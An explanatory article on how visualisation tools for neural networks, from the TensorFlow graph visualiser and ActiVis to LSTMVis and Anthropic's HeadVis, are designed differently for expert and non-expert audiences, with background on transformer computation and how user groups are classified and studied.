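# Deep learning visualisation tools for experts and non-experts: how the intended audience shapes interpretability interfaces

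## What these tools show and why every one of them must leave things out

An interpretability interface is an interactive display of what a neural network computes or has learned. Researchers and engineers use such displays to study models and find out why they fail. Students and curious members of the public use others, often in a web browser, to learn what a neural network is. All of these tools draw on a very large quantity of numbers, and each can show only a small part of it. Designers have to choose that part differently for experts (people who build, train or study neural networks) than for non-experts (people without training in machine learning).

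### Networks, layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes numbers as input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and outputs other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph contains a cat. Between the input and the output are layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the output of the layer before it.

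A neuron is the small unit of computation inside a layer. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2. One common function turns every negative number into zero, so this neuron's output would be 0.

During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures the error as a single number called the loss, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this many times, and the weights normally stay fixed afterwards.

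Activations are the numbers a network holds at one point in its computation for one input. According to *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field by Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), a user can recover them at any layer by passing data through a trained network. Because activations change with every input, a picture of them shows how the model processes one sentence or image, while a picture of weights shows the model itself. A user who confuses the two will take a fact about one sentence for a fact about the model.

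### How a transformer predicts the next token

The transformer is the type of network behind ChatGPT and most other current language models. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it is small enough to run in a browser and researchers have studied it closely.

The first step cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), "Data visualization empowers" becomes four tokens because "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers". The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In GPT-2 small, the list has 768 entries. The model adds to this a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

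From there on, each token has a vector that every layer updates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer computes something from the stream's current contents and adds the result to the stream, where it stays unless a later layer removes it.

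GPT-2 small has 12 blocks in sequence, and each block updates the stream twice. First, its 12 attention heads move information between tokens. Then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of neurons, processes each token separately.

An attention head sets how much each token draws on earlier tokens. For every token it computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The attention score between token *i* and an earlier token *j* depends on how well the query of *i* matches the key of *j*:

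$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. The exponential function makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores for each token add up to one, so they act as shares. The head then mixes the value vectors in those proportions and, after one more multiplication, adds the result to the stream of token *i*. The sum runs only over positions up to *i* because a mask blocks later tokens. Many papers call these shares "attention weights", an unfortunate name because they are activations, which change with every prompt, and not weights in the sense above.

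After the last block, the model converts the last token's final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

### What a display can draw on

These interfaces often show seven things. Two of them describe the model itself and stay the same whatever the user types.

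Designers usually draw the architecture, the plan of which operation feeds which, as boxes or dots joined by lines. This works well for small networks, but in large ones the crossing lines produce what Hohman and colleagues call "hairball" pictures, which hide any pattern. The same diagram can show the weights as the colour or thickness of the lines, but GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, nearly all of them weights, according to *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025). At one pixel each, they would fill about sixty full-HD screens.

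Activations exist only once the network has an input. Interfaces usually show them as a strip or grid of coloured cells, or as coloured backgrounds behind the words of the text. A single neuron's activation often has no clear meaning, so some newer interfaces display "features" instead, which are patterns that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the activations. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes one system for exploring these features.

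Attention patterns show the scores of one or more heads, as a grid or as lines between words. They are tempting because they look like an explanation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the scores omit the size of the vectors the head mixes. A token can have a high score and still add almost nothing to the head's output if its value vector is tiny.

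Attribution heatmaps colour each word or pixel by its estimated influence on the output. One family of methods estimates influence from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input number. Another removes a token, runs the model again and records how far the probability of the predicted word falls. If it does not fall, the method counts that token as having no influence. Ferrando and colleagues note that plain gradient scores can saturate, and that researchers devised further methods to improve them. The display also leaves out detail, because a gradient method yields a score for each of the 768 numbers in a token's input vector and the usual heatmap combines them into one shade per token.

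The last two summarise many inputs, or a whole training run. Two-dimensional maps reduce each input's activations, which can have hundreds of entries, to a dot on a scatter plot, so that inputs the network represents similarly tend to land near each other. The layout depends heavily on the algorithm and its settings, and Hohman and colleagues single out t-SNE, a popular choice, as sensitive to its settings. The axes may also have no meaning. Training curves plot the loss or the accuracy as training proceeds. They quickly show whether a network is learning, but a single number per step doesn't show which inputs it still gets wrong.

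### Counting the numbers in one small model

Even a short prompt produces thousands of attention scores in GPT-2. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the model's default settings as 12 layers (the blocks above) with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads. With a ten-token prompt, the first token has one attention score in each head, to itself, the second has two, and so on up to ten. That makes 55 scores per head and 7,920 in all.

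The attention scores turn out to be the smallest part of the computation.

| Quantity, for a ten-token prompt | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 144 heads × 55 | 7,920 |
| Residual stream, on entry and after each block | 13 × 10 tokens × 768 | 99,840 |
| MLP neuron activations | 12 blocks × 10 tokens × 3,072 | 368,640 |
| Scores for the next token | one per vocabulary entry | 50,257 |

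This is already more than half a million numbers, not counting the queries, keys and values. The number of attention scores also grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. At 1,024 tokens, the longest text GPT-2 accepts, the 144 heads produce about 75.6 million scores.

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Kimi's model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers, 7,168 numbers per token and a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. A full attention grid for one head at that length would hold about 550 billion scores. But 69 of the 93 layers have no such grid. They use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running memory matrix, updates it at every token and lets some parts of it fade faster than others (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). The other 24 layers look back over the whole text. In K3.1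 Pro, the November 2026 successor, those layers use at most 2,048 selected positions for each token, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The residual stream has also changed. Kimi (2026) describes K3 as retrieving representations selectively from earlier layers, whereas older designs accumulate them uniformly. A display that teaches GPT-2 correctly therefore teaches only part of how a model like K3 works.

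### Why a designer has to select

One answer is to shrink everything until it fits. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) does this with a grid of thumbnails that has one row per layer and one column per head. Clicking a thumbnail enlarges that head. The coarse shapes are visible at a glance, and some heads plainly do different jobs from others. But the words are too small to read until the user clicks, and the printed grid leaves out half the layers and half the heads in each remaining layer, so it shows 36 of the 144 heads.

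Much of what remains is also less informative than it looks. Vig and Belinkov found that, on average, 57% of GPT-2 small's attention went to the first token of the sentence, and in some heads over 97% did. They judged this attention uninformative and excluded it from their statistics. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) measured about 56% over most of the model's layers, then altered the computation to find the cause. Blanking out the first token's own vector but keeping its position vector changed almost nothing. Replacing the first position's position vector with the second's cut the figure to under 2%. The attention therefore depends on the position and very little on the word there.

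A newcomer who sees thick lines running to an opening "The" may wrongly conclude that the word matters a great deal to the prediction, even though the picture is accurate. A designer could remove those lines, fade them or explain them, but removing them would be a poor choice in a tool for people who study this effect.

Experts also leave things out, and can leave out more than non-experts do. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They replaced activations at chosen points with activations from a similar sentence about three other people, and measured how far the model's preference for the right name dropped. They found 26 attention heads which, at the token positions where they matter, make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. A display of those 26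 heads would suit that question but could be useless for another.

Their results also show that a designer who leaves out every head that looks inactive can miss some that matter. Some heads contributed little to the answer in a normal run, but copied the name when the researchers disabled the heads that usually did so. Wang and colleagues also excluded the MLPs, and their explanation failed the hardest of their own tests, so even a careful selection by experts was incomplete.

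For newcomers, Cho and colleagues leave out different things, showing only one block and one head at a time with a visual hint that there are more. Nobody could find the 26 heads that way, but a newcomer needs to see one attention head working before a grid of 144 can make sense.

What a tool shows and leaves out depends on what its users know and want to do, so the tools fall into two kinds. Some help people investigate a particular model, and others help people learn how such models work.

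Anyone who sets out to build or judge either kind has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Who will use the tool, what do they already know, and what do they want to get done?
2. If they build or study models, which parts of the computation do they need to reach, and how will they get from an overview to a single head or neuron?
3. If they are newcomers, what should they see first, and what can wait until they ask for it?
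4. When a technique comes from research, how much of it can a designer simplify before the display becomes false?
5. How can a designer tell whether newcomers learned anything, as opposed to enjoying themselves?
6. How can a designer tell whether experts found something true that they would otherwise have missed?
7. What happens when experts and non-experts use the same display?
8. Which design advice for each audience has evidence behind it, and which is still a guess?

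## Deciding who the tool is for

Three people might use an interpretability interface for different reasons. A dermatologist has a program that classifies photographs of moles and has to decide whether to act on its result for one patient. A software engineer has downloaded a trained language model to sort customer complaints and wants to know why it keeps misfiling some of them. A philosophy student uses a chatbot most days and wants to understand how it produces text.

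None of the three has trained or studied a neural network, so a simple split between experts and non-experts groups them together, although they need quite different displays. Researchers have proposed finer divisions since at least 2016, but these differ on where the three belong. A designer who adopts one without noticing can build the wrong tool.

### Sorting people by how much deep learning they know

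Hohman and colleagues order their three groups by knowledge of deep learning. Model developers work mainly on developing, experimenting with and deploying neural networks. Model users may have some technical background but are new to neural networks. They adapt well-known architectures, train small models, or download trained weights as a starting point. Non-experts typically have no knowledge of deep learning, though some have a technical background. This group includes anyone who uses an AI-powered consumer product.

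That makes the engineer a model user and groups the dermatologist with the student as non-experts. Much of the work for non-experts in this survey is educational, so a designer who relied on that label would teach the dermatologist what a neural network is, when she needs to decide whether to believe a particular prediction about a mole.

Hohman and colleagues warn that user groups overlap. For example, a model developer may use a beginner's tool to improve their intuition. So the fact that experts use a tool is poor evidence that it suits their work.

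*A user-based taxonomy for deep learning visualization* (Yu and Shi, 2018) divides users into four groups: beginners, practitioners, developers and experts. It counts experts separately from developers, so it uses "expert" more narrowly than usual. Alongside these groups, it lists four purposes: teaching concepts, assessing architectures, debugging and improving models, and visual explanation. The extra group doesn't help much here, because it divides people who already work with models more finely and still puts the dermatologist and the student together as beginners.

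### Sorting people by job

Another approach groups users by what they do with the model. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) described three roles while designing LSTMVis, a tool for exploring recurrent neural networks, an older type that reads text one word at a time. Architects develop new kinds of network or modify existing ones. Trainers apply a known architecture to a field they know well, as a bioinformatician might. End users run a trained network on new data, without necessarily understanding how it was trained.

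Strobelt and colleagues' examples of "end users" are data scientists and product engineers, not members of the public. The engineer with the downloaded model fits this role well. The dermatologist and the student fit the roles badly, which is unsurprising because the roles came from meetings with a language-processing group and a computational biology group.

*State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 67 interactive systems, keeps the three names but redefines "end users" as people with limited or no knowledge of deep learning, such as clinicians, other domain experts and the public. By this definition, all three of our people are end users. Readers who assume the term means the same thing in both papers will mistake advice about product engineers for advice about doctors.

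The survey counted 27 systems for architects, 30 for trainers and only 10 for end users. It excluded educational systems built on simplified simulations, so the 10 don't include everything available to people outside the field. It also assigned each system to the least expert group able to use and fully understand it, assuming that trainers and architects can understand whatever end users can. That assumption seems doubtful for a medical system. An architect may understand every part of the network but not know whether a highlighted patch of skin is clinically interesting. Architects may also have no use for a display they understand.

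These categories are loose enough that researchers classify LSTMVis differently. Strobelt and colleagues aimed it mainly at architects, then added trainers to the intended audience after feedback on a first prototype. Hohman and colleagues discuss it as a tool for model users, and La Rosa and colleagues list it as one for trainers.

Newer schemes based on roles have the same difficulty with people who don't work with a model. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), a framework for designing explanations of AI systems, has developers, validators, operators and subjects. The subjects group is useful because it includes the dermatologist's patient, but a student who neither runs the model nor is affected by its decisions has no obvious place. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) sorts people by the action they can take: developers may change a model's design, deployment engineers may control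 its behaviour in one application, and clinicians have to justify a diagnosis. Whether a tool supports such actions is a good test of a tool for professionals, but a newcomer may want to understand something without acting on it.

### Two kinds of knowledge, and a separate question about purpose

The dermatologist is hard to place in most of these schemes because she is an expert in medicine but a beginner in machine learning. Machine-learning knowledge lets a person judge how a model works and how far to trust a method for inspecting it, while domain knowledge lets them judge whether the model's behaviour makes sense in the field where people use it. If an attribution heatmap highlights a ruler beside the mole, the dermatologist can see at once that something is wrong, and a machine-learning researcher may know that the heatmap method is itself unreliable. Neither can do the other's checking,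 and a single scale from novice to expert doesn't capture this difference.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, built their framework around this objection. They divide knowledge into three types:

- Formal knowledge is theory of the sort found in textbooks, which people acquire through long education.
- Instrumental knowledge is knowing how to apply theory, which people learn by practising with tools.
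- Personal knowledge comes from a person's own experience and values, and is hard to write down.

Each type can concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the milieu, meaning the surroundings in which people encounter the system, from the clinic or courtroom to wider society. That gives nine combinations, and one person can have several. The dermatologist has all three types in medicine but may have none in machine learning.

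Knowledge from one area can also carry over to another. Suresh and colleagues cite an interview study in which medical practitioners asked for an "AI primer" but already expected a model's output to be imperfect, because they had used other clinical technology. They could also propose test cases for the model. A designer who assumes such people know nothing relevant wastes much of what they could contribute.

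The framework keeps a person's purpose separate from what they know. It has two long-term goals, understanding a model and trusting it, and seven more immediate objectives:

1. debug or improve the model
2. check that it complies with rules
3. decide how to act on its output
4. justify an action to somebody else
5. find out how it uses one's data
6. learn about a domain
7. contest a decision

Five tasks fall under these, such as assessing whether one prediction is reliable, and the same task can serve several objectives. People with very different knowledge can share any objective. For example, a nurse who sees the model fail every Tuesday may have the best clue to the fault, even though people usually think of debugging as a developer's job.

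People who know little about machine learning may want a tool for research rather than for lessons. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen philosophy graduate students a research technique for reading a language model's intermediate layers. After a tutorial, the students investigated their own questions. One student, a beginner in machine learning, used the technique for research by looking for gender stereotypes in the middle of the model's computation.

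The table shows where the three people fit in six of the schemes. Some placements are judgement calls, especially those for Yu and Shi and for *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, which are based mostly on the plain meaning of the labels.

| Scheme | Dermatologist | Software engineer | Philosophy student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hohman and colleagues | Non-expert | Model user | Non-expert |
| Yu and Shi | Beginner | Practitioner | Beginner |
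| Strobelt and colleagues | Poor fit | End user | Poor fit |
| La Rosa and colleagues | End user | End user | End user |
| *Beyond Technocratic XAI* | Operator | Developer or operator | No obvious place |
| Suresh and colleagues | Knows medicine; wants to act on an output and justify it | Has practical knowledge of machine learning; wants to debug | Knows AI products from daily life; wants to learn how they work |

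The choice of row changes what the designer builds. All ten end-user systems in La Rosa and colleagues' survey rely on feature attribution, the family of methods behind heatmaps. A designer who followed that precedent would show each of the three people a heatmap of one input. This might help the dermatologist with her one patient. It would do little for the engineer, whose problem is a pattern across hundreds of complaints. Grouping the misfiled complaints by what they have in common would help more. The student would see which words mattered but learn almost nothing about how the model turns words into a prediction.

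No end-user system in the survey showed what individual neurons or layers had learned, and La Rosa and colleagues took this as a sign that such explanations are specific to deep learning experts. The inference is weak, because it may only be that nobody had built such a tool for end users, and the philosophy students were reading a model's layers within a few years.

Recent papers also disagree about whether domain experts need explanations of single predictions or of the model's general behaviour, which affects what a designer puts on the first screen. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), which sorts users by expertise into domain experts, data analysts and data scientists, says that non-experts may care about a single prediction while machine-learning experts may care more about general behaviour. *Survey for Categorising Explainable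 AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) says nearly the opposite about domain experts. They need less help with single cases, because they can often judge those from the raw data, and they value understanding how the model works overall. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* favours explaining single cases to clinicians, who need to know which input features led to a diagnosis.

Differences in purpose probably explain much of the disagreement. A dermatologist who must justify a biopsy to a patient needs an explanation of one prediction. If she is on a committee deciding whether to buy the program, she needs to know which kinds of mole and skin it gets wrong. Her knowledge is the same in both cases, so classifying users by knowledge alone cannot determine which screen to show her.

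For this reason Suresh and colleagues' framework is the best of these starting points, though the evidence for it is limited. They used it to classify the users and needs in 58 papers and found every category in more than one paper, so the vocabulary covers the literature. This doesn't show that designers who use the framework build better tools, and with nine kinds of knowledge and fourteen needs, it gives little guidance about which to put first. A designer can get most of the benefit by describing the user in one specific sentence, such as "a dermatologist with no training in machine learning who has two minutes to decide whether to act on one prediction".

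### What "non-expert" has meant in actual studies

Researchers who test tools on non-experts have to decide who qualifies as one, and they have used very different criteria. The table covers studies of three tools. Transformer Explainer is the GPT-2 display by Cho and colleagues. PatchLens lets newcomers run two research techniques on large language models in a browser. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, describe a web application that pairs research displays with explanations written by a second model.

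| Study | Whom the researchers recruited | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, Transformer Explainer | People who rated their familiarity with generative AI at 1 to 3 out of 5 and wanted to learn how it works | 90 people, 30.0% of them from computer science and information technology |
| Lincroft and colleagues, PatchLens main study | People with no AI research, model-development work, specialised degree or university-level teaching, and at least moderate interest | 61 people, 52 of whom used generative AI several times a week or more |
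| Lincroft and colleagues, early workshop | Philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research | 13 people, one with a computer science background |
| Eidt and Feldhus, ELIA | Computer science undergraduates | 18 people, mostly with novice or intermediate experience of language models |

Cho and colleagues' rule depends on self-assessment, and the highest rating they accepted was "aware but don't understand". A programmer who is new to transformers can honestly choose that rating. But many programmers have already met vectors, matrices and probability distributions, which Transformer Explainer shows, while someone from a hospital ward may not have.

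Lincroft and colleagues asked about background instead, so the same person could qualify for one study and not the other. Somebody with a master's degree in machine learning who modestly chose 3 would get into only the first study, while a well-read amateur who chose 4 would get into only the second. Asking about background doesn't exclude all programmers either, only those with a formal background in AI.

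Both rules also rely on people telling the truth. Lincroft and colleagues removed four participants who had submitted the opening survey repeatedly, changing their stated AI background until they passed. Completing the study paid $12 and failing the screening paid $0.14, so people had an incentive to lie.

All the participants in the ELIA study were computer science students. Eidt and Feldhus nevertheless divide them into novices, intermediates and experts by their experience with language models, and use these groups to draw conclusions about non-experts. An "expert" in this study is an undergraduate with more of that experience than the others, and does not necessarily build or study neural networks.

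### Why the results cannot simply be pooled

If these groups were combined, the average understanding of the roughly 170 non-experts would depend heavily on who was in each group. Suppose, for illustration, that people from computing score 80% on a quiz and everyone else scores 60%, whichever tool they use. A group with 30% from computing would average 66%, while a group of computer science students would average 80%. The second group's tool would look 14 points better even though it was no better at teaching people.

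Randomly assigning participants to the materials being compared largely avoids this, since each group should contain a similar mix of people. Lincroft and colleagues compared two tools this way, and Cho and colleagues compared their own tool with a blog post and a video. Even then, an average of the differences from several studies is hard to interpret if the tools help some kinds of non-expert more than others, as they may. An animated matrix multiplication, for example, could help a programmer but not a nurse. Each team also wrote its own test, so a score of 70% may not reflect the same understanding in different studies.

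The main studies of Transformer Explainer and PatchLens are also limited because they admitted only people who said they were interested in the subject. Their results are a reasonable guide to visitors who seek out such a tool, but a poor one to students in a compulsory class or staff whose employer has told them to use it.

It would help if researchers reported separately whether participants can program, have studied machine learning, have trained a model, and know the field in which the tool will be used. Readers could then compare programmers in one study with programmers in another.

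The same details help a team that cannot recruit the people it has in mind. Suresh and colleagues suggest that medical students might stand in for doctors in testing a diagnostic tool, because both groups have formal medical knowledge. By that reasoning, ELIA's participants could stand in for some software developers. But Eidt and Feldhus also hope to reach domain experts and policymakers, and computer science undergraduates share little of either group's knowledge. When stand-ins lack the relevant knowledge, a team should recruit at least a few of the people it wants to reach or limit its claims to the people it tested.

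## Designing for people who build or study models

An expert user might be an engineer whose program for sorting questions by topic keeps mislabelling one category, and who wants to know what to change before training it again. She has to inspect that program at full size, because a small demonstration model won't have the same fault. One mislabelled question may be a fluke, so she needs to see many of them and compare them with questions the program labels correctly. Once she has a guess about the cause, she needs a way to check it.

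In *ActiVis*, Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) report much the same from more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook. Many kept their own test cases, whose right answers they knew. For example, a program that detects travel plans should react to "Let's take a cab". Others learned little from single examples, because each had thousands of numerical features, so they preferred to define groups, such as all articles on one topic. Their training data could run to billions of rows, and they developed new models every day, so they had no use for a tool that needed new code after each small change.

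People who study models but don't have to repair them have slightly different needs. Strobelt and colleagues talked to deep learning experts and identified three goals: form a hypothesis about what a network's internal state captures, refine or reject it, and compare models and datasets.

Three tools from 2016 and 2017 each met some of these demands. They are now outdated, but current tools still use most of their ideas.

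### The TensorFlow graph visualiser

TensorFlow, Google's library for building neural networks, stores a model as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and each line is data passing between operations. Standard drawing software produced tangled diagrams even for the simple linear model used as TensorFlow's first exercise. *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow* (Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues, 2017) solved this by changing the graph before drawing it.

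The visualiser starts by taking constants and logging operations out of the main layout. Each of these connects to only one other operation, so removing it cannot break a path between the rest. The visualiser then groups the remaining operations using the folder-like names that programmers could already give them for debugging. It shows each group as a box that the user can open and close, and merges all the lines between two boxes into one.

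The boxes for operations that compute gradients, save the model and report errors connect to every main layer, so their lines still run across the whole picture. The program moves these boxes to one side and puts a small icon wherever a line used to end. The user can move any box back.

Experts lose little when the lines between gradients and layers are hidden, because they already know that training computes gradients for every layer. A newcomer could easily conclude that the gradients have nothing to do with the layers.

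Developers at Google used the diagram to check that their code had built the model they intended. According to Wongsuphasawat and colleagues, many also renamed operations repeatedly until the diagram matched their own idea of the model, especially before sharing it. Renaming can hide an unexpected connection inside a closed box, though it can't add a false one.

In *Model Explorer*, Li and Jin (2024) describe a later Google viewer that keeps the original tool's nested boxes and works out a layer's layout only when the user opens it. Their example is a language model with almost 2,000 nodes, which they consider nearly impossible to understand without the nesting.

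### ActiVis

The graph visualiser shows how a model is built but not how it responds to data. ActiVis, which Facebook deployed on its internal machine-learning platform, shows both.

The user clicks a layer in a diagram of the model, and a grid of circles appears. Each column is a neuron and each row is either one example or a group of examples. Darker circles mean stronger activations. The user can define a group by almost any property, such as its correct label, the model's answer or a phrase in the text. For a group *g*, the program averages each neuron's activation over the examples in it:

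$$\bar{a}_{g,n} = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{i \in g} a_{i,n}$$

Here $a_{i,n}$ is the activation of neuron *n* on example *i*. The computation grows in proportion to the number of examples and takes about as long as testing the model, so the method can handle very large datasets.

Averaging a neuron's activation over a group of questions can hide differences between them. A neuron with an activation of 1 for half the questions and 0 for the other half gets a circle of the same shade as a neuron with an activation of 0.5 for all of them. Users can check for this by adding single questions as rows beneath the average. They could not make this comparison in Kahng and colleagues' first version, which used different displays for examples and groups and could show only one example at a time.

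They illustrate the finished tool with an invented user, Susan, whose model sorts questions into six categories. A side panel shows each question as a small square, with correct answers on the left and mistakes on the right. Susan notices that the model labels many questions about numbers as requests for a description. She reads them and finds that they often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She groups all the questions that begin this way and adds the group to the grid. The group's activations show no clear pattern, which suggests that the model hasn't learned to tell the different kinds of "What is" question apart. She then trains new models with different settings.

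Susan could have found the "What is" pattern by reading the mistakes in a spreadsheet. The grid also gave her a clue about whether the model represented these questions distinctly.

Kahng and colleagues' second version showed a block of activations for every operation, which could mean nearly a hundred blocks for a complex model. They found this too overwhelming, and the engineers usually cared about only a few layers. The final version therefore opens with the diagram and shows activations only for the layers the user picks.

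Another change, the addition of a t-SNE map of the examples, is harder to defend because such maps can mislead. A researcher had asked for more detail about each neuron, so the team first tried showing the spread of its activations. They replaced this with the map after others warned that it could also mislead, since a pattern may involve many neurons at once.

### LSTMVis

ActiVis is most useful to someone who already knows which groups of examples to compare. LSTMVis lets a researcher start with one phrase and find others that the network processes similarly.

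Strobelt and colleagues designed it for recurrent networks, which update a list of numbers at each word. They call each of these numbers a hidden state. LSTMVis draws each one as a line that rises and falls along the sentence, which with several hundred of them gives a thicket. The user then drags across a phrase and sets a threshold, ℓ. The program keeps only the hidden states that stay at or above the threshold throughout the phrase:

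$$S_1 = \{c : h_{t,c} \geq \ell \text{ for every word } t \text{ in the phrase}\}$$

Here $h_{t,c}$ is the value of hidden state *c* at word *t*. The user can also require the states to be below the threshold just before or after the phrase, which excludes states that are always high.

Next, the program searches the dataset for passages in which many of the same states are high. If the selection contains states 4, 17 and 88, the program ranks a passage with all three above one with only two, and breaks ties in favour of the passage with fewer other high states. The top 50 passages appear one per row, and the user can colour their words by grammatical type or any other label supplied with the data.

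While studying a network trained on newspaper text, Strobelt and colleagues selected the phrase "a very marked improvement". The tool's matches were all other noun phrases, and they began with different words. This suggested that the network had learned something about phrases, although it was trained only to predict the next word. The researchers said the tool could not confirm this, so they tested it outside the interface. They computed the set of high states for every noun and verb phrase in a labelled collection and found that the two kinds separated.

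They had also tried starting from an overview, as visualisation designers often recommend, but maps and summary statistics of all the hidden states revealed few readable patterns in large datasets. At Facebook, by contrast, an engineer testing ActiVis found the overview of the model's architecture a useful place to start. An overview may help more when it shows named parts with known functions than when it shows hundreds of unlabelled numbers.

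### HeadVis

Anthropic published HeadVis, a tool for investigating attention heads, in May 2026. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's language models.

A neuron is fairly easy to study because a program can collect the texts that activate it most for a person to read. Attention heads are harder because their scores concern pairs of tokens and each head has two functions. Its query and key weights (the QK circuit) determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and its value and output weights (the OV circuit) determine what it copies from those tokens into the residual stream. A head can have a complicated rule for choosing tokens and a very simple one for copying, so HeadVis analyses the two separately.

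#### Finding a head and reading its attention

The user begins with a scatter plot in which each dot is an attention head. The axes and colour can each show the head's layer, its number within the layer or one of several computed metrics. Heads with extreme values on a metric often have an interpretable function.

One metric is the induction score. An induction head helps a model repeat text that appeared earlier. In an example from Lin and Chanin (2026), *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, a passage mentions the species *Glenea anticepunctata* several times. At each token of a later mention, the head attends to the token that came after that token's previous occurrence, which is what the model should produce next. The score is the head's average attention on token pairs that fit this pattern in ordinary text.

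Clicking a dot in HeadVis opens passages from a large dataset, sorted by how strong the head's attention gets. HeadVis colours each token by the highest attention score it gives to any earlier token. Hovering over a token shows where that attention goes, and pressing a key switches the colours to the attention each token receives.

The colours in Anthropic's *headvis* ignore the first position in the text, according to the code's instructions. This stops first-token attention of the kind seen in GPT-2 from dominating the display, but it would make the display less useful to anyone studying that effect.

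#### Attributions through the two circuits

Attention patterns show which tokens a head attends to, but often not why. For any pair of tokens, HeadVis can break the attention calculation down into features of the kind a sparse autoencoder extracts. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar method the year before.

Before the exponential function turns them into shares, a head's scores are products of a query and a key. Suppose feature *m* is active with strength $a_m$ at the later token, and feature *n* with strength $b_n$ at the earlier one. In simplified form:

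$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} \approx \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n \, \frac{(W_Q f_m) \cdot (W_K f_n)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The vectors *f* are the features' directions in the residual stream, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key weights. Each term is the amount that one pair of features adds to or subtracts from the score. HeadVis lists the largest terms. It treats the OV circuit similarly, pairing features at the earlier token with features that the head writes at the later one.

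Luger and colleagues used this on a head that seemed to be an induction head but behaved oddly on poetry. At the word "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hadn't appeared before. In the strongest pair of features, the one at "gleam" responded to an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the one at the line break responded to a line break following an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break. So the head was doing ordinary induction, except that it matched rhymes instead of identical words.

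#### Narrow tasks give a misleading picture of a head

Earlier research at Anthropic had identified an attention head that helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues looked at the same head across a broad dataset and found that it also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and of years from 1000 to 1999, which the model splits into two tokens ("1" and "776" for 1776).

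HeadVis lets users quickly check whether an attention head's behaviours are distinct. It plots the head's query, key and output vectors for many pairs of tokens in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. In one head, three behaviours formed separate clusters, and Luger and colleagues concluded, fairly confidently, that the head had three unrelated functions.

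A head for answering multiple-choice questions turned out differently. None of the passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, and the map showed one continuous cloud. The attributions suggested that the head more generally finds content the model has marked as relevant and copies it. In one passage the content was a sentiment label, and in another it concerned which of two speakers came next. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of passages and can't yet state the behaviour precisely enough to test it.

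The hardest head attended mostly between places and people. In one passage it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets" to Kidd, even though he is better known as a Net. The researchers therefore suspected that the head picks out items that don't belong. They generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

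The vectors were consistent with this. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of cities elsewhere, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (identical directions). In the residual stream, the vectors for countries and their own cities are slightly similar (0.17), so the head's weights reverse the relationship.

Many passages in the dataset still didn't fit. In one, "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", attended strongly to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. Nobody could have worked out why from the words and attention lines alone. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

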